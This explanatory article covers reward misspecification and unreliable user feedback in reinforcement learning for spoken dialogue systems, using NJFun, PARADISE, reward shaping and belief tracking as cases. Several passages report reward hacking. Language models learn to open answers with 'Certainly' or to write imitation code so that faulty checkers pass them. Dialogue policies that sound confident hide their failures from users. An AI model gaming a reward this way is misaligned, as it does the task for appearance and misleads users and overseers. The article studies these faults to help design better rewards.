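# Reward misspecification and noisy user feedback in reinforcement learning for dialogue and language understanding

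## How a dialogue system learns from reward and feedback

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or text, usually to help them with tasks such as finding a restaurant, booking a flight, playing a song or editing code. For a long time, designers wrote the system's side of the conversation by hand, as a flow chart. From the late 1990s, researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the system takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Young, Gašić and colleagues trace this approach to Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2013).

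Reinforcement learning trains a dialogue system to increase a numerical reward. The reward stands in for whether the user got what they came for, which the system cannot observe. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and what the designers or users want, such that raising the reward can make the system worse. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the designers meant it to measure. Designers can use users' ratings and reactions to try to reduce the mismatch, but this feedback is unreliable, and some kinds of unreliability do far more damage than others.

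### One request, from speech to reply

A caller might tell an airline's telephone system that she needs a flight to Boston. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) traces a similar request through such a system. Speech recognition first converts the audio into a ranked list of guesses at the words, called the N-best list, and gives each guess a confidence score, which estimates the probability that it is right. The top guess might be "Book a flight to Austin" at 0.80, with "Need a flight to Boston" below it at 0.05. Language understanding then converts each guess into a dialogue act, a statement of what the speaker intends, such as flight(to=austin). A control module updates its record of the conversation and chooses a dialogue act in response, perhaps confirm(flight(to=austin)). The output module turns that act into a sentence and then into speech, asking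 the caller to confirm a flight to Austin.

Errors can enter at each of these steps, but in spoken systems of that period most problems began with the first. Williams reports that in AT&T's commercial systems the top guess was right 92.1% of the time on yes/no questions, 77.6% on questions about a city and state, and 77.7% on the open question "How may I help you?" The yes/no recogniser was 99.8% accurate when callers kept to words it could handle, but they often changed the subject, spoke to a colleague, hesitated or said nothing. Confidence scores are of limited help because any cut-off accepts some errors and rejects some correct guesses.

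A dialogue system can misunderstand a request even when it recognizes the words correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing*, Lin (2023) gives the example of a voice command to play music. The system must still identify the type of request and find the database entry that best matches the item the user named. The same words can mean different things, and some of the examples used to train the system's components are mislabeled.

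An early recognition error can derail the rest of a conversation. In a dialogue that Williams reprints from a travel system at Carnegie Mellon University, the system asked for the caller's full name and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The system then asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. The caller answered "Neither", got the same question again, gave in and said Georgia, and soon afterwards asked to start over.

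Designers have to decide at every turn what the system should do, such as whether to confirm "Athens" first or ignore it because the question asked for a person's name. An open question can shorten the call but produces more recognition errors than a narrow one. Confirming an answer makes the information more reliable but lengthens the call, and at some point the system has to commit and issue the ticket. Williams estimates that a hand-drawn flow chart covers roughly 100 or 1,000 situations, while a practical system may have 10 billion or more possible actions. This gap is the practical reason for letting a program learn the choices.

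### Policy, reward and return

The rule by which a system chooses its next action is its policy, written π. The standard mathematical setting for learning one is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over the whole conversation, with later ones counting for less:

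r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Because the return covers the whole conversation, a question that costs a little now can pay for itself three turns later. (If the system makes a single choice per request and sees the outcome of that choice only, the problem shrinks to what researchers call a contextual bandit.)

A dialogue system doesn't know which state it is in, unlike the system in a plain Markov decision process. Young and colleagues divide the dialogue state into the user's goal, what the user actually said last, and the history of the conversation, and the first two are hidden. The partially observable version of the process therefore adds a set of observations O, such as N-best lists, and a function P(o | s, a) for the probability of each observation given the state and action. The system keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible dialogue state. It starts with a belief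 b₀ and revises it after each turn. The policy π(b) then maps beliefs, rather than known states, to actions.

The reward affects how sure a dialogue system should be before it acts. Williams describes a simulated ticket-booking task with three cities, in which the system earns 10 points for printing the right ticket, loses 10 for printing the wrong one, and loses 1 for each question. Suppose the system's best guess at the trip is right with probability p. Printing at once earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. If the system first asks the caller to confirm the guess, it nets 9 when the guess is right, and 8 when the guess is wrong and one further question identifies the trip. Assuming that the recogniser gets these answers right, and ignoring discounting, confirming first earns 9p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + p on average. Printing at once is therefore better only when p is above 18/19, or about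 95%.

If a designer who wants shorter calls sets the penalty at 3 per question, the same calculation puts the threshold at 14/17, about 82%, so the system will print tickets that have up to an 18% chance of being wrong. Both policies are optimal for their rewards. Whether the second is a good policy depends on how callers feel about wrong tickets and long calls, and the designer has guessed at that. Williams wrote in 2010 that researchers did not have a good understanding of how to set the reward, and that in practice they tried different values until the resulting policy looked reasonable. A common choice was 20 points for a successful dialogue minus one point per turn.

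### Success that only the user can see

Atari games provide a true score, so Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, could corrupt the rewards on purpose, train a program on them, and then measure how well it played by the true score. A telephone call has no such score. Su, Gašić and Young note in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* that often only the user knows the user's goal.

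In laboratory experiments, researchers pay people to pursue assigned goals so that a program can check afterwards whether the system met them. Even then, it may be unclear whether a dialogue succeeded. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, include a dialogue in which the user's task was to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system named a restaurant and gave the number. The user never asked for the address, thanked the system and said goodbye. The automatic check marked the dialogue a failure, but the user rated it a success. The user's rating seems fairer, because the system had answered everything the user asked, but a reward based on the check would have penalised it.

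Three separate things can go wrong, and they are easy to confuse because they all result in a system that disappoints people. The reward may omit or misweigh something that matters. For example, a booking reward with no term for price gives full credit for the most expensive flight to Boston. The dialogue state may be hidden from the system, so that even with a good reward it books a flight to Austin for someone who said Boston. Or the feedback may misreport the outcome, as when a caller says the booking went well and later finds the wrong date on the ticket.

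The remedies also differ. Better recognition helps with the Austin booking but not with the missing price. More honest callers wouldn't fix the price either if they are asked only whether they got a ticket to Boston. Some evidence for this comes from a language model experiment described in *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. A judge model scored answers against a written list of medical criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge removed that trend, but judges that assessed the answers without the list still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the criteria more accurately, but this did not correct the faults in the criteria themselves.

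### Asking users and watching them

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, or a yes when asked whether the call succeeded. Implicit feedback is behaviour that designers interpret as a judgement, such as rephrasing a request, interrupting, continuing to listen, or keeping an edit.

Explicit feedback measures the right thing, but it is hard to collect and often unreliable. Su and colleagues note that real users often will not prolong a conversation to answer questions about it, and paid users frequently answer inaccurately. Young and colleagues expect many people to say "Yes" regardless, out of politeness, and others to say "No" because they had unrealistic expectations of the system. In a doctoral thesis on the problem, Su describes the reliability of users' answers as highly variable. Young and colleagues also estimate that training a realistic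 policy with standard methods takes around 100,000 dialogues, which would require feedback from many users.

Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the user and is available from every conversation, but someone has to decide what each behaviour means. A caller who hangs up early may have the answer or may have lost patience. The restaurant user's thanks and goodbye look like success in the transcript, but the task sheet recorded a missing address. A mistaken interpretation affects every dialogue in which the behaviour occurs.

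### Random and systematic error

Take a policy whose true success rate is p, and suppose that a share e of all ratings gets flipped at random, successes into failures and failures into successes. Real successes contribute (1 − e)p to the observed success rate and real failures contribute e(1 − p). The sum is

observed success = e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as e is below one half, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive, so a better policy still gets a better observed score. Suppose policy A truly succeeds in 80% of dialogues and policy B in 70%. If a fifth of the ratings are flipped, A still scores higher, 68% to 62%, though the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.

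This is random error, meaning that the mistakes do not depend on what the system did, once one knows whether the dialogue succeeded. Its main effect is to increase the amount of data needed. Telling A from B with the same confidence takes about three times as many dialogues when a fifth of the ratings are flipped, and over thirty times as many when two fifths are. If the error rates are known, a designer can correct the distortion on average. When a fifth of the ratings are flipped, the method of Wang and colleagues counts each reported success as 1.33 and each reported failure as −0.33, so that real successes average 1 and real failures average 0.

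Error in user feedback is systematic when some system behaviours lead to more mistakes than others. Suppose users report every real success correctly but report some failures as successes. Policy A succeeds in 80% of calls, and its failures are mostly obvious, so users report only 10% of them as successes. Policy B succeeds in 70% of calls, but it ends each one with a smooth, confident confirmation, so users don't notice 60% of its failures at the time. A's observed success rate is 80% + (0.1 × 20%) = 82% and B's is 70% + (0.6 × 30%) = 88%, so B ranks above A even though it is the worse policy.

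| Errors in the ratings | Policy A, true success 80% | Policy B, true success 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% |
| 20% flipped at random | 68% | 62% |
| 40% flipped at random | 56% | 54% |
| 50% flipped at random | 50% | 50% |
| 60% flipped at random | 44% | 46% |
| 10% of A's failures and 60% of B's pass as successes | 82% | 88% |

The last row contains fewer mistakes than the second, because only 2% of A's ratings and 18% of B's are wrong, against 20% for each under random flipping. But collecting more dialogues makes the last row's wrong ranking more certain. Correcting for an average error rate does not help either. Over equal numbers of dialogues from A and B, 40% of failures are rated as successes. Applying this figure to both policies gives estimated success rates of 70% for A and 80% for B, the reverse of their true rates.

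Callers' politeness can be harmless or harmful to training, depending on whether it varies with what the system says. If three callers in ten would call any failed dialogue a success, whatever the system had said, A scores 86% and B 79%, so A still ranks above B. If callers are politer to a system that apologises nicely, training will favour apologies.

Most of the controlled evidence on how reward errors affect learning comes from language models trained with automatic checkers, where experimenters can add errors and still know which answers are correct. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in a mathematical model that, with random errors, the direction of learning depends on the rate at which a checker passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. The policy improves when this difference is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it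 is negative. When both error rates equal e, the difference is 1 − 2e, the same factor as above. Their experiments on code generation agreed with the model. However, the rule somewhat understates the harm random error can do. Gupta and Joshi cite one model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose training collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where the rule predicts only slower progress.

The clearest test of systematic error is in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums with decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts at moderate rates delayed learning but made little difference to final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the checker passed any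 answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began opening with it and stopped improving at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker, by Gupta and Joshi's figures. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Errors in user feedback on live systems are less clear-cut than the keyword filter's, but training still moves a policy towards whatever earns undeserved approval, provided the policy already does it occasionally. An error rate measured before training is therefore a limited guide to the errors that will appear during it. Egashira and colleagues saw collapse from errors that were very rare at the start. In another run, the checker accepted near misses, and by about step 50 it was passing almost every wrong answer the model gave.

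In the example of A and B, an auditor who knew the callers' goals would find that about one in five of B's reported successes was false, compared with one in forty of A's. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a dialogue system, that means finding out each time what a sample of users really wanted.

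## NJFun: a hand-written reward for a telephone guide

NJFun was an experimental telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey. Researchers at AT&T built it around 2000 and trained it on calls from real people, which few had tried before. Their hand-written reward gave a call 1 if NJFun looked up exactly what the caller's task sheet specified, and −1 otherwise.

### Two kinds of choice, 42 times over

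Callers to NJFun could ask for nine kinds of activity, from wineries to zoos, and narrow the search by place and time of day (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002, *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*). NJFun asked for the activity, the place and the time in that order, each at most twice. It then searched its database, treating anything it had failed to get as "any".

The designers fixed most of NJFun's behavior by hand and left two choices to learning. The first was how much to let the caller lead. NJFun could open with "How may I help you?" and listen for any mixture of activity, place and time, or it could ask for an activity and listen only for activities. The second was whether to confirm what it had heard ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or move on.

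These choices could ruin a call. One caller wanted a historic site in Stanhope. After failing twice to get the location, NJFun asked what time of day the caller wanted to go. The caller answered "Stanhope", but the recogniser was set to accept only times and returned nothing, so NJFun searched the whole state and found 11 historic sites. The caller rated the call "bad".

NJFun kept 14 variables to run a call, but the researchers gave the learning program only seven:

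- whether NJFun had greeted the caller
- which item it was working on
- whether it had a value for that item
- how confident the recogniser was, or whether the caller had said yes or no to a confirmation
- how many times it had asked
- whether it had listened broadly or narrowly
- whether there had been trouble with an earlier item

Together these produced 62 possible states. NJFun could choose between two actions in 42 of them, which makes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

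For training, 54 AT&T employees from outside the project made 311 calls, working through the same six tasks in the same order. Whenever NJFun had a choice, it chose at random. It opened with the broad question in 156 calls and the narrow one in 155. The researchers then estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. From these counts a program calculated the value Q of taking action a in state s:

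Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. The researchers set γ to 1, so Q is the expected final reward if NJFun takes action a now and the best actions afterwards. The program repeated the calculation until the values converged, and the learned policy takes the action with the higher Q in each state.

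That policy opened with "How may I help you?", usually asked a narrower question when it had to ask again, and confirmed answers mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low. The confidence level at which it stopped confirming was different for activity, place and time. Singh and colleagues write that they would not have predicted its pattern for asking again.

### Completion rose, but ratings did not

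Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to the learned policy. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good.

| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed exactly | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy of the three items (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
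| Caller's verdict, bad to good (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "Easy to find the place I wanted" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "Knew what I could say" (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| "NJFun understood what I said" (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| "Would use it regularly" (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The first three measures come from the system's logs, and all depend on whether NJFun got the activity, place and time right. The other five come from the callers, and none changed by more than chance could explain. With only 21 test callers, the survey could easily have missed a modest change, so this doesn't show that callers were indifferent to getting the right answer. But the reward did not include ease, length or willingness to call again, so there was little reason to expect these to improve. The researchers also asked every caller for a rating of good, so-so or bad, and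 could have trained on that instead.

The average completion rate also combines different results for early and later tasks. In callers' first two tasks, completion fell from 66% under random choices to 55% under the learned policy, a drop that could be chance. In the remaining four tasks, it rose from 46% to 69%, which is very unlikely to be chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy slightly favours experienced callers because most of the training calls came from people who had already used the system twice. This is plausible, but the fixed order of the tasks makes it impossible to separate the effect of experience from the difficulty of particular tasks. Test callers also had a consistent system to get used to, unlike training callers, whose system kept changing.

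The reward counted every call equally, so a larger gain among other callers could hide a loss among newcomers. If these figures are accurate, the learned policy would lower overall completion when newcomers made more than about two thirds of calls, as they might on a public information line. The researchers noticed the problem only because they broke the results down by task. They suggest retraining the system if newcomers turn out to be its main users.

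Random choice is also a weak baseline. To compare the learned policy with standard hand-designed ones, the researchers selected the training calls in which NJFun's random choices matched each policy. The 12 calls that matched the learned policy had an average reward of 0.67. The best hand-designed policy, which always asked broad questions and always confirmed, averaged 0.27 over 11 calls. The difference could be due to chance, and 0.67 is probably too high because the same calls helped to select the policy. The researchers' model predicted an average reward of 0.534, or about 77% completion, and the test callers achieved 64%.

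### What 62 states left out

The seven state variables did not include whether the caller was new, so the learned policy could not have learned to treat newcomers differently, for example by asking them narrower questions, even if the reward had favoured doing so. They also left out the recogniser's average score over the call and most of the detail about earlier items.

NJFun's state also could not include what the caller wanted. If the recogniser returned "Lambertville" with high confidence, NJFun was in the same state whether the caller had said Lambertville or Morristown. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a partially observable model, which would keep a belief state, is often more appropriate.

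The researchers kept the state small because they had few calls. Even with 62 states, NJFun visited eight of them fewer than ten times, and adding a yes/no variable for experience would have roughly doubled the number of states. To test their simplified model, they drew 1,000 policies at random and compared the value it predicted for each with the average reward of the training calls that matched that policy. The correlation was 0.31, rising to 0.5 for policies with more than ten matching calls. The model therefore captured something about how callers responded, but this was a fairly lenient test because the model was built from the same calls.

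### A bonus for success, minus one per turn

NJFun's reward did not penalize long calls, so a long call that ended with the right winery received the same reward as a short one. The common reward of 20 for success minus one point per turn does penalize length, but the designer still has to choose the size of the penalty.

A hasty policy might succeed in 80% of calls and average 6 turns, while a careful one succeeds in 95% and averages 10. With a bonus of 20, the hasty policy scores 0.8 × 20 − 6 = 10 and the careful one 0.95 × 20 − 10 = 9. With a bonus of 40, they score 26 and 28, so training would now favour the careful policy, even though the callers and the policies are the same.

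The ranking switches at a bonus of about 26.7. The careful policy takes 4 extra turns on every call and raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, so each additional success takes 4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 26.7 extra turns. A bonus of 20 means the designer would accept at most 20 extra turns for each additional success. Only the ratio of the bonus to the turn penalty affects the ranking, so a bonus of 40 with a penalty of 2 per turn gives the same ranking as a bonus of 20 with a penalty of 1.

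A turn penalty also makes random errors in feedback more harmful. If the reward depends only on success, a better policy still scores higher on average than a worse one when a fifth of the success reports are flipped at random. With a turn penalty, the flipped reports shrink the difference that success makes to the reward, but the penalty per turn stays the same because the system counts turns without error. A bonus of 40 then has the same effect on the comparison between policies as a bonus of 24 with accurate reports, which is below the switching point.

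| Reward | Hasty policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus 20, accurate reports | 10 | 9 |
| Bonus 40, accurate reports | 26 | 28 |
| Bonus 40, a fifth of reports flipped | 21.2 | 20.8 |

A designer who correctly valued success at 40 turns would therefore end up with the hasty policy. Correcting for the known error rate would restore the right ranking of the policies.

### PARADISE: taking the weights from users

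Instead of guessing the weights, a designer can try to estimate them from what users say. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed a method for this, also at AT&T. People carry out assigned tasks with a system and then fill in a satisfaction survey. The researcher records how well each dialogue met its task and how much it cost the user, for example in turns or in utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict satisfaction:

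Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success, the cᵢ are the costs, and α and the wᵢ are the fitted weights. N converts each measure to a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of items that match the task sheet and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

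Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on two train timetable systems. System A gets more of the callers' details right, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66 for System B. But A's dialogues have 27 repair utterances each, compared with about 10 for B, and its callers rate their satisfaction at 2 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.5 for B. The regression weights success at 0.40 and repairs at 0.78, so B scores 0.44 and A scores −0.44. A reward built this way can give a higher score to the system that makes more mistakes if users dislike repairs enough.

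The fitted formula omits dialogue length because long dialogues in this data nearly always had many repairs (the correlation is 0.91). This does no harm when the formula only predicts satisfaction. As a reward, though, it would let a policy add any number of turns without penalty, provided they were not repairs. Training then produces dialogues that differ from the sample used to fit the regression.

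Marilyn Walker used PARADISE as a reward to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000), she trained ELVIS on 219 dialogues with 73 users, using the PARADISE score of each dialogue as its final reward. She argued that user satisfaction alone was not enough, because a system that fails to help users complete their tasks will not succeed.

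The most detailed criticism comes from Lars Bo Larsen, who applied PARADISE to a Danish telephone banking service. In *On the Usability of Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Larsen (2003) objects that no hard evidence shows that satisfaction depends linearly on these measures. Plots of satisfaction against recognition accuracy are seldom straight and sometimes bend sharply at a threshold. He also found no published evidence that the AT&T questionnaire measured what it was supposed to. κ requires test scenarios with clearly defined goals, so nobody can calculate it for ordinary calls.

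Larsen's own fit explained 51% of the variation in satisfaction, and the four AT&T fits he reprints explained between 38% and 55%. The formula therefore missed about half of what made users more or less satisfied. His data suggest that one reason may be that users did not always know when a task had failed, and so could not mark the system down for it. He analysed 35 callers who had needed an extra call to get through their two tasks. All 35 reported completing both, but only 60% had.

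He still considered PARADISE a powerful tool for comparing similar systems. His questionnaire was quite different from AT&T's but produced similar weights, which he took as a sign that both might be measuring the same thing.

However, the weights do not always apply to other users. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a PARADISE model, fitted to novices' dialogues with a telephone system, that could not predict experienced users' scores for the same system. Given how differently NJFun's policy performed in early and late calls, a reward fitted to one group of users may well be wrong for the other.

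### Reward shaping: spreading the score over the call

NJFun and ELVIS both received their reward at the end of the call. If a ten-turn call fails, a single final score does not show which turn caused the failure, so the learner needs many calls to work it out. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards during the call.

Careless additions to a reward create new faults. Suppose a designer adds 5 points for every confirmation to the common reward, which subtracts 1 point per turn. Each time the system repeats "Did you say Lambertville?", it gains a net 4 points, so the best policy is to keep asking forever.

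Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a call of T turns, these extras add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. If Φ is zero at the end of every call, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the call started and not on anything the system did, so it shifts the score of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. With a potential of 5 for each confirmed item, confirming the town earns 5 points the first time and nothing the second, and the system gives all the points back when the call ends.

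Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for systems that can observe the state, and other researchers later extended the proof to belief states. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) applied it to a restaurant guide in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*. They trained a neural network on simulated dialogues to predict a dialogue's total reward as a sum of contributions from each turn, and used these contributions as the potential. The underlying reward was still 20 for success minus one per turn. With simulated users, the shaped system learned faster over the first 1,000 dialogues than a system without shaping or one with a hand-written shaping rule. With paid human users, it learned faster in the early part of a 400-dialogue run, though this result is an average over only three policies for each version.

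A group in France used shaping differently, to turn scores for whole dialogues into rewards for each turn. In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012), experts score complete dialogues, and a program uses these scores to estimate how good each state is. The reward for each turn is the change in that estimate. These rewards add up to the discounted estimate for the dialogue's last state, which replaces the experts' actual score. El Asri and colleagues accept that this works only if the last state is a good indicator of how well the dialogue went.

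El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013), in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, tested the method on a simulated restaurant guide that needed three items from the user. They scored each dialogue automatically, by this formula:

score = −3 × empty items + 0.25 × right items − 0.75 × wrong items − 0.015 × turns

After 600 training dialogues, the policy trained with shaping averaged 0.13 (± 0.09) and the one trained on the final score alone averaged 0.007 (± 0.10). The intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. The shaped policy confirmed all three items and took 11.6 turns, while the other averaged 0.8 confirmed items and about 8.6 turns. The shaped policy's calls were longer because of the reward weights. Getting an item wrong instead of right lowers the score by a full point, the same as 67 extra turns, so three extra turns made little difference. A designer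 who cared more about callers' time would have considered the shaped policy a failure.

Su and colleagues object that a related method, published by the same group in 2014, changes the best policy, whereas true shaping does not. The same objection seems to apply to the earlier method whenever the state omits something that affects the score. In the 2013 test, the state recorded how many items were empty, filled or confirmed, but not how many were right. The practical effect may have been small, because the estimates in that test followed the scores fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

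Even true shaping cannot repair a bad reward, because it preserves the best policy for the original reward. With a bonus of 20, the hasty policy still beats the careful one by a point after shaping, and training may reach the hasty policy sooner. Shaping would not have put NJFun's novices back into the reward. It also does not correct false reports of success or add missing information to the state.

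### Learning a reward from an automatic score

Later researchers have also trained models to supply the reward. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, argue that systems trained on success or failure alone often perform poorly because the feedback comes so late. They worked with MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of written dialogues about hotels, trains, restaurants and similar services. Their reward model assigns a number to every turn, and they trained it so that the totals for several dialogues would match the ranking of those dialogues by an automatic measure called the Combined Score:

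Combined Score = 0.5 × (Inform + Success) + BLEU

Inform is the percentage of dialogues in which the system offered a suitable venue or service, and Success is the percentage in which it gave all the information the user asked for. BLEU measures how closely the system's wording matches a reference reply.

Their best system reached a Combined Score of 106.83, compared with 104.78 for an earlier method that learned its reward from pairs of dialogues and 97.78 for the system they had built on, which used no learned reward. The Success rate rose from about 75% to 84% relative to the base system, so the gain was not only in wording.

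However, the Combined Score was used both to train the reward model and to measure the result, so the evaluation would not reveal any fault that the score introduced into the reward. The score's weights are also as debatable as a turn penalty. One extra point of BLEU offsets a loss of two percentage points in Success, although few users would accept more failed bookings for more conventional phrasing. Learning rewards from users' own ratings avoids this circularity, but errors in the ratings carry over into the reward.

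Feng and colleagues also had ten people rate replies at 50 points in the test dialogues, as a check independent of the score. The raters preferred the new system's replies to those of two strong earlier systems for both appropriateness and fluency. But they were rating single replies in other people's conversations, and had no bookings of their own to complete.

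## The Cambridge restaurant line: acting without knowing what the caller wants

NJFun kept one value for each item, so once it had accepted the wrong town, it had no record that another was possible. Researchers at Cambridge University built a telephone restaurant guide that instead kept a probability for each possible value.

The Cambridge line covers about 150 venues. Callers can narrow the search by type of food, area and price range, and then ask for a venue's phone number, address and postcode. A program called BUDS (Bayesian Update of Dialogue State) tracks the probabilities, and the policy uses them to choose among 20 kinds of action. The reward is the usual 20 points for success minus one per turn.

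One call that Su and colleagues reprint shows the value of the recogniser's lower-ranked guesses. The caller had settled on a restaurant and asked a question that the recogniser's top guess transcribed as "What is the pub called for free you any?" The words "post code" appeared only in its fifth guess. A system that trusted the top guess would have treated this as a question about a pub, but this system gave the postcode, and the caller thanked it and rated the call a success.

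### Updating the belief

After each turn the system revises its belief state b with this formula:

b′(s′) = η P(o′ | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all previous states s gives the probability of the new state s′ before the system takes the latest speech into account. The term P(o′ | s′, a) is the probability that the recogniser would return the output o′ if s′ were true and the system had just taken action a. The constant η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

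Suppose a caller wants either an expensive restaurant or a cheap one, with equal probability, and does not change her mind. If she wants an expensive one, the recogniser returns "expensive" 80% of the time. If she wants a cheap one, it still returns "expensive" 30% of the time. When it returns "expensive", the belief that she wants an expensive restaurant becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

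If the system asks again and the recogniser returns "expensive" a second time, the belief rises to 0.88. If it returns "cheap", the belief falls to 0.43. A system that stored only the latest result would now search for cheap restaurants, although the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

A value can become the most probable without ever being the recogniser's top guess. Suppose a caller says "Turkish" twice. The first time, the recogniser scores Italian at 0.5, Turkish at 0.4 and Thai at 0.1. The second time, it scores Thai at 0.5, Turkish at 0.4 and Italian at 0.1. If the three foods were equally likely at the start and the scores serve as the probabilities P(o′ | s′, a), multiplying each food's two scores and normalising gives Turkish a belief of 0.16 / 0.26, or 62%.

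Young and colleagues list this as a main advantage of belief tracking, because it helps callers who repeat themselves, as long as the right value keeps appearing among the recogniser's guesses. The calculation also assumes that errors on different turns are independent. If a caller's accent makes "Turkish" sound like "Thai" every time, repetition strengthens the wrong belief.

In a full system, the update also needs a model of the caller, which gives the probability of each reply given her goal and the system's question. With this model, "yes" counts as evidence that she wants an expensive restaurant when the system has just asked "Did you say expensive?" Other models cover the chance that the caller has changed her goal and what the system should remember from earlier turns.

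### When a question is worth a turn

If the system's belief that the caller wants an expensive restaurant is 0.73, recommending one at once takes one turn and earns an average of 20 × 0.73 − 1 = 13.6 points. If the system first asks "Did you say expensive?", understands the answer correctly 95% of the time, and follows it, it earns an average of 20 × 0.95 − 2 = 17 points. Asking is therefore better unless the belief b is high enough that 20b − 1 is at least 17, which happens at 0.90.

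In general, confirming pays while

b < c − k/B

where c is the probability of understanding the answer, k is the penalty per turn and B is the bonus for success. The 92.1% accuracy on yes/no questions that Williams reported for AT&T's systems would lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.87. A higher turn penalty also lowers it, as in his ticket-booking example.

A system that records only "expensive" cannot apply this rule, because it cannot distinguish a belief of 0.73 from a belief of 0.98. If each occurs in half of all calls, the average reward is 16.1 for always acting at once, 17 for always confirming and following the answer, and 17.8 for confirming only at 0.73. NJFun recovered some of this advantage by including the recogniser's confidence in its state, but it could not combine evidence from several turns into one probability.

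### Tests with poor speech recognition

Flo, a prototype nursing-home robot at Carnegie Mellon University, probably had the first spoken dialogue system to use this approach. Flo told people the time, their medication schedule and what was on television, and drove to the kitchen or bedroom on request. Its onboard microphone was some way from the speaker and picked up background noise. *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) describes a model of these tasks with 13 states, which represented what the user wanted, and 20 actions, half of which were questions. A correct action earned 100 points, most wrong ones lost 100, and a relevant question lost 1.

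In one exchange, a user wanted Flo to go to the bedroom and the recogniser returned "flo that that hello be". Flo asked which place the user meant. The recogniser then returned "flo the bedroom any i", which was enough for Flo to set off for the bedroom.

Over 100 simulated dialogues, the belief-based policy averaged 230.7 points per dialogue, compared with 49.7 for a conventional policy that treated the state as known. However, the simulation generated requests and recognition errors from the same model that the researchers had used to compute the policy, so this was a best case. They then had three people try both policies on the robot, in random order, and label each action as correct, acceptable or wrong. The times below apparently count actions.

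| User | Errors per request, belief-based | Errors per request, conventional | Time per request, belief-based | Time per request, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.63 | 1.42 |

The system recognized User 2's speech poorly. For this user, the belief-based policy took about a third longer to meet requests than the other policy but made roughly an eighth as many errors. The system recognized User 3's speech best, and there the two policies earned similar rewards per action. Belief tracking should matter less when there is less doubt, so this pattern is expected, but three users are too few to establish it.

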